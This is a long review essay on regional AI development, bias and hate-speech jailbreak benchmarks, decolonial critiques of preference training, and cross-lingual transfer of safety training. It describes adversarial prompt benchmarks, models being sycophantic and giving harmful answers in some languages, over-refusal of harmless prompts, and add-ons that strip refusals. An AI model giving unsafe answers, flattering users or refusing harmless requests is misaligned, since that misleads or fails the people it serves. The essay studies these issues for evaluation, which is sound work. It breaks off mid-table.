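The best argument for building separately is that a country with its own weights, data and engineers can keep a model running when a foreign supplier changes its terms, and can decide for itself what to correct. LatamGPT offers only part of that independence because it comes under Meta's licence and runs on Microsoft's cloud, for which the October agreement added $250,000 in credits. CENIA planned to train later versions on a new supercomputer in northern Chile costing nearly $5 million. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile has warned that LatamGPT has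 no chance of competing with the large global models.

Araujo asks whether the region needs to train a model or could instead collect data that improves any developer's models. Newer models will soon outperform any model the region trains, but a good collection of regional text and questions stays useful for years. That seems right for knowledge of Chilean dishes or Peruvian festivals. However, the region would give up some control, because foreign developers would decide whether to use the data.

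### Adapting: MiJaBench

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, used a standard Northern method, attacking a model to see whether its safeguards hold, to test which groups those safeguards protect. Developers usually report a single score for all hateful requests. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, the researchers suspected that this score obscured large differences between the groups the requests target.

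The MiJaBench benchmark has 43,961 prompts that try to make a model produce hateful material about one of 16 groups. Thirteen groups appear in English and nine in Portuguese, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. The team started from existing collections of hateful statements in each language, because an insult can lose its meaning in translation. A language model then turned the statements into prompts, using the same range of settings and attack styles for every group. The team tested 14 models on the prompts and had three large models vote on whether each answer was safe. On a sample of 2,112 answers, the vote agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

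Within a single model, the refusal rate varied by up to 42% depending on the group. The largest Qwen 3 model tested refused 31% of the prompts about Black people but only 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. For groups that appear in both languages, the table shows how many percentage points the average refusal rate across models was above or below the overall rate in each language.

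| Group targeted | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The order is similar in English and Portuguese, but the range in Portuguese is less than half as wide. The Brazilian team therefore found the larger inequality in English, although researchers outside the US and UK often expect safeguards to be most uneven in other languages. This result is the best case for adapting the agenda because it is as useful to an American developer as to a Brazilian one.

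Brito and colleagues think that models have memorised protections for the groups most prominent in American debate rather than learning a general idea of hatred. This explanation fits the low position of disabled people, but it fits the position of women less well because American debate pays attention to them.

The prompts also differ more than the team's phrase "identical adversarial attacks" suggests. The attack styles are the same for every group, but the underlying statements for each group come from a separate sample. If the statements about disabled people were subtler than those about Black people, models would miss more of them without treating the groups differently. Changing only the name of the group in each prompt would show whether models treat the groups differently. The English and Portuguese statements also come from different collections, which may explain some of the difference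 between the languages.

Refusal rates varied more between groups in larger models. Between the smallest and largest Qwen 3 models, the average refusal rate rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that increase was inevitable, because a model that refuses almost nothing must refuse all groups at similar rates, but the spread also roughly doubled relative to the average. Size alone does not determine the spread, since a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters refused 36% of the prompts, with a spread slightly smaller than the largest Qwen 3 model's.

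The team then trained that small Llama model with Direct Preference Optimization, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. Its refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%, which suggests that the training can also protect groups missing from the training data. However, the preferred answer in each pair was always a refusal, and MiJaBench has no harmless prompts. As with the Singlish model, some of the gain could come from the model refusing more often in general. The models in the study, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old, and current ones may do better.

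### Bias in Spanish: SESGO and EDIA

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) adapts an American bias test called BBQ. Each question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something good or bad. The description contains the answer in one version of the question but not in the ambiguous version, where the model should choose "unknown". The team, based mainly in Bogotá, kept 1,642 BBQ questions that also made sense in Latin America and wrote 2,514 new ones from popular sayings and social-media posts.

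All 1,344 questions about migrants are new. BBQ's questions about nationality reflect American prejudices, for instance against people from China, India or Syria, while in Colombia and Peru much of the hostility is toward Venezuelans. On ambiguous questions, all six models in the study did worst in this category. GPT-4o mini had a bias score of 0.514 on migrants, where zero is perfect, and 0.006 on gender, a category in which nearly all the questions came from BBQ. Developers may have trained their models to avoid the American stereotypes but not the local ones, although the new questions may also be harder.

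The bias score needs careful reading. Its size is

√((1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²)

where T is the share of answers that are wrong in a way that fits the stereotype, and O is the share that are wrong in the opposite way. In one comparison Llama 3.1 scored 0.573. Its errors would have given it 0.551 even if they had favoured neither group, so the number mostly measures how often the model was wrong.

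Robles and colleagues conclude that bias training designed for English does not transfer well to Spanish. Their own comparison, which put the same BBQ questions to each model in both languages, only partly supports this. On ambiguous questions, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did clearly worse in Spanish, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better. When the description contained the answer, all six models did worse in English.

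Adapting a test can also carry over the original's assumptions. SESGO takes 666 of its 684 questions about gender from BBQ, on the grounds that gender stereotypes are similar across Western societies. That may be true, but a test made mostly of American questions is unlikely to show where the stereotypes differ.

Luciana Benotti's group at the Argentine foundation Vía Libre gives users more of the choice. Its tool, EDIA, lets people without technical training, including secondary-school students, inspect a language model for bias, according to *SALA 2026* (Nanton, 2026), an attendee's account of a regional AI conference where Benotti presented it. This comes close to the Kharagpur group's hope that communities would define harm for themselves. But different classes' findings are hard to compare, and even harder for a developer to use in training.

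*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a shared site, LatamBoard, to bring scattered benchmarks together. Researchers would publish their benchmarks there under open licences and run them on different models using one standard procedure. The site would sort benchmarks by task, then field, then language variety, because Chilean Spanish differs from Colombian Spanish. This would make results easier to find and compare, but foreign developers could still ignore them.

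## Relational and decolonial objections to how AI values are defined

Developers decide what a model should value largely by training it on people's choices between answers. A shared site for Latin American benchmarks would make models easier to compare, but it wouldn't change this method. Some philosophers and computer scientists who draw on African, Hindu, Confucian and Buddhist thought object to the method itself. Others object to who controls it, and compare the companies in control to colonial powers.

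### Three assumptions behind preference training

Standard practice assumes that individuals hold values, that a choice between two answers reveals those values, and that developers can combine everyone's choices into one score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a closely related set of views "preferentist" and reject most of it. They work at MIT, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge, so some researchers in the US and UK share these doubts.

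The focus on individuals starts with data collection. One rater sees a request and two answers, and marks the better answer without consulting anyone else it might affect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this treats preferences as fixed, complete, and independent of context and other people.

A rater's choice between two answers also reveals little about why they made it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds confident. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad when a parent is ill, a rater may pick an answer because they care about family duty, or just because they like its tone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and sometimes have no common scale for weighing one value against another.

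Raters can express only the preferences that the available answers let them express. If both answers advise putting a job ahead of a parent, a rater who would put the parent first can't show it by choosing between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that leading models give such similar answers that the usual data collection misses well-known differences in values around the world. The team developed a way to sample more varied answers, which helped standard training methods learn those differences. They used it to build Community Alignment, at its release the largest open multilingual preference dataset, in which several people judge answers to the same request and explain their choices in words.

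The assumption about combining choices is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores.

Here is an illustrative example. Answer A tells the person to take the job, and answer B says to settle the matter with the family first. A group that makes up 70% of the raters prefers A 90% of the time. The other 30% of raters come from a group that prefers A only 20% of the time. The pooled rate is

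0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The reward model has no information about the groups, so it learns only that A wins 69% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.8. The language model then favours A for everyone, including the people who would choose B four times out of five.

The next stage of training can make this much more lopsided. The usual method has a setting, β, that limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.8/β). If the model began with no leaning and β is 0.1, the odds become about 3,000 to 1, so a 69% majority among the raters produces a model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

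Pooling also loses some information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 2 points on their own scale, and 40% favour B by 4 points. By the same formula, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 2%, so A wins about 54% of comparisons. Yet on average people favour B by 0.4 points. This assumes that a point means the same to each person, which is debatable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes training on pooled preferences as serving a "mythical" representative user. It measures the loss to real users as the ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average that training achieves.

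*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method of pooling ratings amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Raters who understand this therefore have a reason to exaggerate. The paper proposes learning a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. *PAFO* (2026) instead trains one reward model on everyone's choices, then continues training a copy on the minority's choices. This works only if the developer knows who belongs to which group.

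### Ethics that starts from relationships

Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, is often summed up in the phrase "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that AI grew out of a Western view that the ability to reason makes someone a person. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi treats personhood as a state that people maintain by serving their community and can lose and regain. Mhlambi judges conduct by whether it supports social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Predictive policing fails this test because it reduces people to data points and separates them from their community, which weakens both the people and the community.

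A developer who accepted this would test how a system changes relations among people, as well as whether each user liked the answers. Development would also take longer. Mhlambi said in an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that papers on Ubuntu and AI typically describe a problem and list values such as care and harmony, but don't show how these would change a decision. It finds more substance in work on privacy. When someone uploads a phone's contact list or a genetic test, the data also reveal something about friends and relatives who never agreed. On an Ubuntu account, a developer would need the individual's consent and also the agreement and continuing oversight of a body that represents the community. Some writers propose holding the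 data in common. Tiribelli's *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) similarly proposes redefining autonomy as something people have through their relationships, because the usual principle misses many harms to already marginalised people.

*Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) combines Ubuntu with Black feminist thought and parts of cognitive science. Birhane, then at University College Dublin, argues that data scientists mistake their own viewpoint for a neutral one, and that any remedy should begin with marginalised people because they suffer most from faulty systems and are better placed to recognise the harm. For example, some systems that detect pedestrians make more errors with dark-skinned people. A developer might add more photographs of them to the training data, but Birhane would first ask what the system is for and who it could hurt. Better detection helps when the system steers a car,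 but it may only improve surveillance when the system directs police cameras. Sambasivan's group made much the same point about the trackers that Indian cities put on sanitation workers.

Birhane also wants developers to find out why a pattern exists before they use it to make predictions. If a developer working on a hiring model finds that few women succeed in engineering jobs, they would next examine the workplace, and might decide not to build the model at all. Birhane offers critique and questions and deliberately gives no list of solutions, which leaves developers without a way to decide between two vulnerable groups that want different things.

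These arguments mostly concern systems that sort or score people. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) extends them to chatbots. A companion chatbot that remembers its user and mirrors the user's emotions can create a strong attachment over weeks or months, even if each reply looks harmless. The paper's conclusion that preference training cannot represent relational ethics at all goes too far, because a developer could ask raters to compare records of whole relationships, or ask the user's family as well as the user. But that would cost far more than comparing two replies, and the usual comparisons of single replies do miss this kind of harm.

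Confucian ethics also begins with relationships, but gives each one its own duties. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) lists the tradition's five central relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, friend and friend, and ruler and subject. A developer following this approach would write different standards for a tutor, an assistant and a companion, and test each system against the duties of its role. The paper suggests that a Confucian might urge caution about entering relationships with AI at all. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, raises a similar worry about chatbots that listen and console but do not share in human social life.

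Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on Confucius. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by all stakeholders. This avoids a difficulty in the Confucian version. Four of the five traditional relationships place one party above the other, so a developer who borrowed them would have to decide whether an AI tutor should expect deference.

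### Decolonial AI and the use of dharma

Decolonial writers use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply the term to technology companies and governments that set standards for people who have little say in them. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, and the third at Oxford.

They give the example of an American health programme whose algorithm used patients' past medical costs to select people for extra care, and rejected Black patients more often than white ones. Using cost as the measure put value for money ahead of fairness, although it looked like a technical choice. Building a reward model involves a similar choice, because somebody decides whom to ask and what to ask them.

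Mohamed and colleagues want developers to question such assumptions during the technical work instead of leaving them to a later ethics review. They also propose "reverse tutelage", in which powerful institutions learn from the people their systems affect. For example, when users exposed the limitations of a system for scoring toxic language, its developers improved later releases and documented the changes. Developers could also use citizens' juries, design systems jointly with communities, and support groups such as the African machine-learning network Deep Learning Indaba.

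Most of this is compatible with preference training. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish a decolonial view that rejects imitation of the West from one that keeps existing knowledge and makes room for alternatives, which is close to the Brazilian idea of *antropofagia*. They also warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed.

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Varshney, an American Hindu at IBM Research in New York, argues that companies treat their own moral views as universal and impose them through closed models that others cannot retrain. Values such as helpfulness and harmlessness are uncontroversial in the abstract but leave questions open: "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom? Honest in what way?" Varshney also objects that developers express values only as explicit instructions, whereas Hindu traditions often teach through stories,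 painting and dance.

The alternative relies on a distinction in Hindu thought between common and particular *dharma*, or right conduct. Common dharma includes duties that apply generally, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. Particular dharma depends on a person's situation and relationships, so a soldier can believe in non-violence and still kill an enemy in battle, and a doctor can value truth but lie to spare a patient from shock.

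Varshney's design for AI has four parts:

- an open model as the base
- small add-ons, each trained on one community's values, which may come from stories as well as rules
- a public library where people can use and revise the add-ons
- a selector that chooses one or more add-ons for each request, depending on who is asking and in what situation

The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. A table of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA represents the correction as the product of two narrow tables, which together hold about 66,000 numbers if each is 8 numbers wide, or 0.4% as many as the full table. Many more communities can afford to train an add-on than to retrain a whole model.

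Varshney uses a story from the *Mahabharata* to argue that a free model is of little use to a community that can't pay for the computers to adapt it. Ekalavya, a tribal youth, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of the royal instructor Drona. Drona then demands his right thumb as a fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he learned.

A partial example already exists in East Africa, where Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service, continued training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili and taught it to answer questions about health and farming. Jacaranda could not have done this with a closed model. But adding a language and local facts is easier than choosing between rival moral views, which Varshney's selector would have to do constantly.

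If a young couple from different castes asks whether to marry, the selector could apply an add-on from one family's caste association or one from a Dalit rights group, and the two would give opposite advice. Varshney suggests choosing with a bandit algorithm, which tries options and learns from feedback which ones work best. Someone still has to decide what counts as good feedback, so the selector reintroduces the problem of combining people's judgements. Varshney acknowledges that no benchmarks exist for harms specific to one context, and that testing for them will need new methods.

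### A Buddhist proposal to hold values loosely

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether a machine should have fixed values at all. It draws on the Buddhist idea of emptiness, which holds that nothing exists independently of everything else. For alignment this would mean that no value is correct in every context, so a developer should train a system to hold its beliefs and goals loosely. (Zeng Yi's super co-alignment also draws partly on Buddhist thought.)

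The proposal can be expressed mathematically. In a common model of learning, a system weighs an existing belief against new evidence by the precision, or confidence, it assigns to each. A belief with nine times the precision of the evidence moves a tenth of the way towards it, while a belief with equal precision moves halfway. A system that gave its goals low precision would be easier to correct when a goal turned out to be mistaken.

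The system might also be easier to talk out of a refusal. A user's insistence that a request for nerve gas is harmless is also evidence, and the system would need some reason to hold that one prohibition firmly. The paper expresses doubt that a rule imposed from outside would be robust, and hope that AI can develop its own understanding of emptiness. A developer would then need to check whether the system understood emptiness or had only learned to talk as if it did.

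### Divided traditions and local majorities

None of these traditions offers one agreed set of values. In *Against Relationality*, a reply to Birhane, St Johns argues that African ethical frameworks include beliefs in patriarchy and natural hierarchy, and that European thinkers such as Wilhelm Dilthey and Max Weber wrote about lived experience long ago. St Johns adds that lived experience can support reactionary as easily as progressive politics, and that minorities need statistics to prove the harm done to them, for example to show that Black women in the United States have the highest rate of pregnancy complications.

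Some of these criticisms don't apply, because Birhane openly draws on European philosophy and cognitive science, and the finding about pedestrians is a statistic. But the points about hierarchy and lived experience are harder to answer. People who have suffered from the same system can draw different conclusions about it, and Birhane gives no method for choosing between them.

African philosophers also disagree about Ubuntu. Thaddeus Metz has tried to base human rights on it, but Oyowe replies that a theory cannot secure individual freedom if it treats communal harmony as the most basic value. Afrika Techno Policy describes Mensah and van Wynsberghe's African feminist critique of patriarchal versions of Ubuntu. They would rework the tradition to account for unequal power between men and women. A developer trying to follow Ubuntu would have to take sides in these disputes.

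Varshney acknowledges similar problems in Hinduism, including the oppression of Dalits and tribal peoples, patriarchal texts, and Hindu nationalists who use decolonial arguments to justify hostility towards Muslims. Varshney replies that people can separate Hindu thought from caste and gender hierarchy, and that the tradition has always welcomed argument. Yet particular dharma depends partly on a person's station, and assigning duties by station is very close to what critics of caste object to. Separating Hindu thought from caste would require a principle that applies to everyone.

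Local control also doesn't stop pooling from favouring the majority. Suppose all the raters in the earlier example live in one country, and the 30% are a religious minority. The pooled rate is still 69%, and the model still gives the majority's answer. Replacing American raters with local ones changes which majority determines the model's answer. This may well be an improvement for a country that foreign companies have ignored, but not for a minority that has more to fear from its neighbours than from those companies.

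Training a separate add-on for each minority would help, but every group has minorities of its own. If developers keep dividing groups, they end up with a model for each person. Varshney sees adaptation to individual users as a useful step. Mhlambi and Birhane would have good reason to object, because personalisation, though an alternative to a single pooled score like relational ethics, still treats values as belonging to individuals.

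### The relativism objection

If right and wrong vary with context, a developer seems to have no grounds for refusing an add-on that teaches contempt for a lower caste. Birhane says relational ethics is "not a call to relativism" and only requires that definitions of fairness stay open to revision as societies change. Varshney also raises the objection but mostly dismisses it as paternalism.

Varshney's distinction between common and particular dharma allows a better answer. Duties not to harm and not to deceive appear in many traditions, and Varshney accepts that existing lists of AI harms already capture them. A developer could treat these duties as a minimum that no community's add-on may override, and let communities decide the rest. People would still argue about what belongs on this fairly short list, and much would depend on interpretation, as the example of the doctor who lies to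 a patient shows.

But no one can enforce such a minimum on an open model. Anyone who can install an add-on that teaches local values can also install one that removes refusals, as TC260 warned in China. Varshney cites an argument that open models add negligible risk, which was easier to believe in 2023, before CAICT's tests, in which novices got working attack code from open models. A company could keep its model on its own servers, offer add-ons and block the dangerous ones, but it would then keep much of the power that Varshney wants to take from it.

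A minimum would also have to be written down, and Varshney distrusts written principles. Some developers train models on a constitution, a document of principles for the model to follow. Varshney objects that companies write these alone and assume they apply everywhere. Anthropic's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Varshney also considers an example of moral universalism. When the United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule, although delegates from China, Lebanon, Chile and India helped write it.

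A written principle may be less parochial than an average of hired raters' votes. Someone in Nairobi can read a sentence in a constitution, object to it and propose a different one, but cannot do that with a score gap of 0.8 when only the developer knows how it arose. The votes also depend on whom the company hired and what it told them to prefer. A written principle has less of an advantage if outsiders cannot change it or if its terms are vague. A model told to be "respectful" has to interpret that word based on its training data, much of which is in English.

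### Which objections survive

The objection to a single pooled score still holds after all of these replies. It follows from the formula and doesn't depend on any premise from Ubuntu or Hinduism. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that a kind of model that can explain each person's choices may be unable to explain the population's. How a developer should respond depends on the question. When people ask about a job abroad or how to address an elder, the model can describe more than one view or ask about the user's situation. But when the majority wants help insulting a minority, the developer needs a principle that doesn't depend on what the majority prefers.

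The relational objection is valid for harm that builds up over many conversations or falls on someone other than the user. When a user uploads relatives' data, those relatives never get to rate the answers, so collecting more user ratings won't protect them. The developer has to give them a say in some other way, such as the community oversight that Ubuntu writers propose for data.

The broader historical claim is weaker, because Western philosophy is not uniformly individualist or universalist, as St Johns and Zhi-Xuan show in different ways. Nor could any tradition discussed here fully replace preference training. But Mohamed and colleagues' objection about power doesn't depend on the historical claim. Even if everyone agreed on the principles, a few companies would still interpret them and decide when to make exceptions, and most of the people affected could not appeal.

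## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

People who argue about whose principles a model should follow assume that it will follow them in every language. Most research on safety training uses English, and researchers disagree about how much of the training's effect carries over when someone writes in Bengali or Yoruba. The best experiments suggest that much of it carries over to languages the model handles well, and much less to languages it handles poorly. But some models are less safe in English than in any other language researchers have tested, and nobody has fully explained why.

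The concern dates from 2023, when a team reported that harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. XSafety, a test from the same year with 28,000 items in ten languages, also found models less safe outside English. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

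### What English training does alone

The most direct test is to teach a model to refuse using only English examples, then try it in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with their refusal dataset in 12 European languages. They started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests, and trained copies of each on different sets of languages. The table shows how often harmful requests got harmful answers, averaged over the six languages with less text: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

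| Refusal training | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages, without English | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

In the larger model, English training alone removed about 87% of the harmful answers in these languages, so most of the effect carried over. The model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, but only 2.1% in Polish. Training in all 12 languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%.

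In the smaller model, English-only training did slightly better than training in every language, which seems to contradict the team's conclusion that English is not enough. However, this model often stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Czech speaker who gets a refusal in English is protected from the harmful answer but may not understand why the model declined.

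The 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so its advantage in the larger model may partly come from the extra examples. The team also trained the small model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples for each, which avoids this problem. Training in English or French carried over best. The model gave harmful answers to 6% of Latvian requests after training in English, but to 35% of English requests after training in Latvian. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, gave similar results.

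These results probably make transfer look easier than it usually is. All 12 languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. The original Llama models could already refuse in several of them, so English training may have restored an existing behavior rather than transferred a new one.

### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in languages further from English. Researchers wrote 500 English prompts, a quarter of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. Ten models answered every version, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

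When a model answered the same prompt in all 12 languages, the answers all got the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. For example, answers to "Are Brahmins superior to other castes?" were labeled "unsafe" in English and Hindi, but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

A single disagreement among 12 languages is enough for a prompt to fail, so the 12.8% makes the models look less consistent than they are. If each language independently matched a model's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match in only about 12% of cases (0.84¹²). The study's consistency scores for individual models are much higher, from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok 3.

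The labels also overlap, because the guidelines for human checkers count an appropriate refusal as safe even though refusals have their own label. A model could therefore decline in both Hindi and Odia and get two different labels. GPT-4o's agreement with the human checkers was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 60,000 answers is in English, so the results measure how much safety varies among the 12 languages, not how far it falls from its level in English.

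There is still good evidence of a problem. Models refused and gave ambiguous answers more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi. Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, a different failure from answering a dangerous one. The choice of model mattered more than the language. Grok 3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, an old and much smaller model.

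### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Besides training models to refuse some requests, developers try to limit sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's opinion regardless of the facts. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and another that disagreed or declined, then calculated which one the model assigned a higher probability, adjusting for length. The table shows how often the agreeable reply was more probable.

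| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, did slightly better in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource one. Gemma 3 did almost equally well in the two groups. Both models did much worse in the last group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. This suggests that "low-resource" is too broad a label and that results depend on whether a model's developer covered the particular language. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

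The rates of 55% to 57% in the last column could mean that the model was close to guessing, not that it had a strong tendency to agree. A model that understood no Khmer would favour each reply about half the time, unless the wording of one happened to be more familiar. Shah and colleagues chose this method because a model's own writing in Khmer may be too poor to judge, but guessing can affect their method too. Guessing is a less likely explanation for their finding that several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

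### African languages

African languages have the least evidence. Lemofouet and colleagues narrowed about 1,500 papers on safety in low-resource languages to 50, and found only a few tests for African languages. One measures how refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Another, UbuntuGuard, checks models against African policies. A third, Uhura, covers truthfulness.

The 50 studies used different models, languages and definitions of harm, and the review doesn't combine them into one estimate. It concludes that safety training mostly helps languages that were already well represented in the text a model was first trained on. In one example, answers that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave Hausa speakers described toxic local products as safe for people. In the European tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the same model gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests. The Hausa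 study reports examples rather than a rate, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the European score alone would have given a developer little reason to expect the Hausa answers.

The review also warns that teaching a model a new language can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training text is harmless. African teams that adapt a foreign model would therefore have to retest its safety.

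### Models that are less safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at different randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

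English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models more often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

An average failure rate can't show why a model fails in a language. The model may be weak in that language, the language may be hard for every model, or a few prompts may behave oddly in translation. To separate these explanations, the team borrowed a method from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of a right answer depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. Here the "pupil" is a language model and a right answer is a safe one:

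P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, as in the formula for reward models. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general robustness
- δ, how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γ, the difficulty of the language for all models
- τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language
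- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has θ = 2 and gets a prompt with β = 0.5 and α = 1. In English the total is 1.5, so the chance of a safe answer is about 82%. Suppose also that Swahili is slightly harder for every model, with γ = 0.3, and that this model is slightly weaker in it, with δ = −0.2. The total then falls to 1.0 and the chance falls to 73%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili, with τ = 1.2, the total is −0.2 and the chance is 45%.

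In this example, τ accounts for 1.2 of the total drop of 1.7. A developer who saw only the 45% might buy a large amount of general Swahili training data, when it would be better to examine this prompt and its subject first. With α = 2, the gap between the languages on this prompt would be wider, with a 95% chance of a safe answer in English and 40% in Swahili.

The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because a language in which every prompt is slightly harder looks the same as a harder language. To separate them, the team used 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language as fixed points and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero. The resulting model predicted safety fairly well for languages left out of the fitting, but a simple table of average rates for each prompt and language did better for developers left out of the fitting.

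Most Grok versions had positive values of δ outside English, confirming that they were safer there. The team checked whether Grok's answers were harmless only because it had failed to understand the requests, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases. After correcting for this, Grok's unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in any low-resource language.

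The figure of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models. When the team repeated the analysis with XSafety, English was again the worst language in 22 configurations, out of 53, but the group no longer included eight of the Grok versions and now included eight more GPT versions. Finding the reversal again makes it less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, but the change in the group means that a model's weakest language can depend on which questions it gets. Grok 3 was the safest model in *IndicSafe*, which used different prompts and an earlier version of Grok.

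Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next. This is a problem when each question is asked only once, as it was for most languages in the safety institutes' joint test.

### Why safety fails to carry over

The simplest explanation is a shortage of training text. A model that has seen little Lao may not recognise a dangerous request in it, and English safety training can't supply the missing vocabulary. Shah and colleagues add that models split words in unfamiliar scripts into many small fragments. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with more fragments per word had higher rates of sycophancy. This is a correlation, although they call it causal evidence. Languages that a model splits badly usually also had little training text, and separating the two effects would require training the same model with different ways of splitting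 words.

In *MPO*, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to the model's behaviour. For a harmful request, they take a safe and an unsafe answer and calculate how probable the model considers each one. The reward gap is the difference per token:

reward gap = log P(safe answer) / its length − log P(unsafe answer) / its length

Lengths are in tokens. A gap of 1.58 means the model assigns each token of the safe answer, on average, nearly five times the probability of each token of the unsafe one, while a gap of 0.04 means the probabilities are almost equal. The table gives the gap and the rate of unsafe answers for two small models.

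| Language | Llama 3.1: gap | Llama 3.1: unsafe | Qwen 2.5: gap | Qwen 2.5: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 1.87 | 13% |
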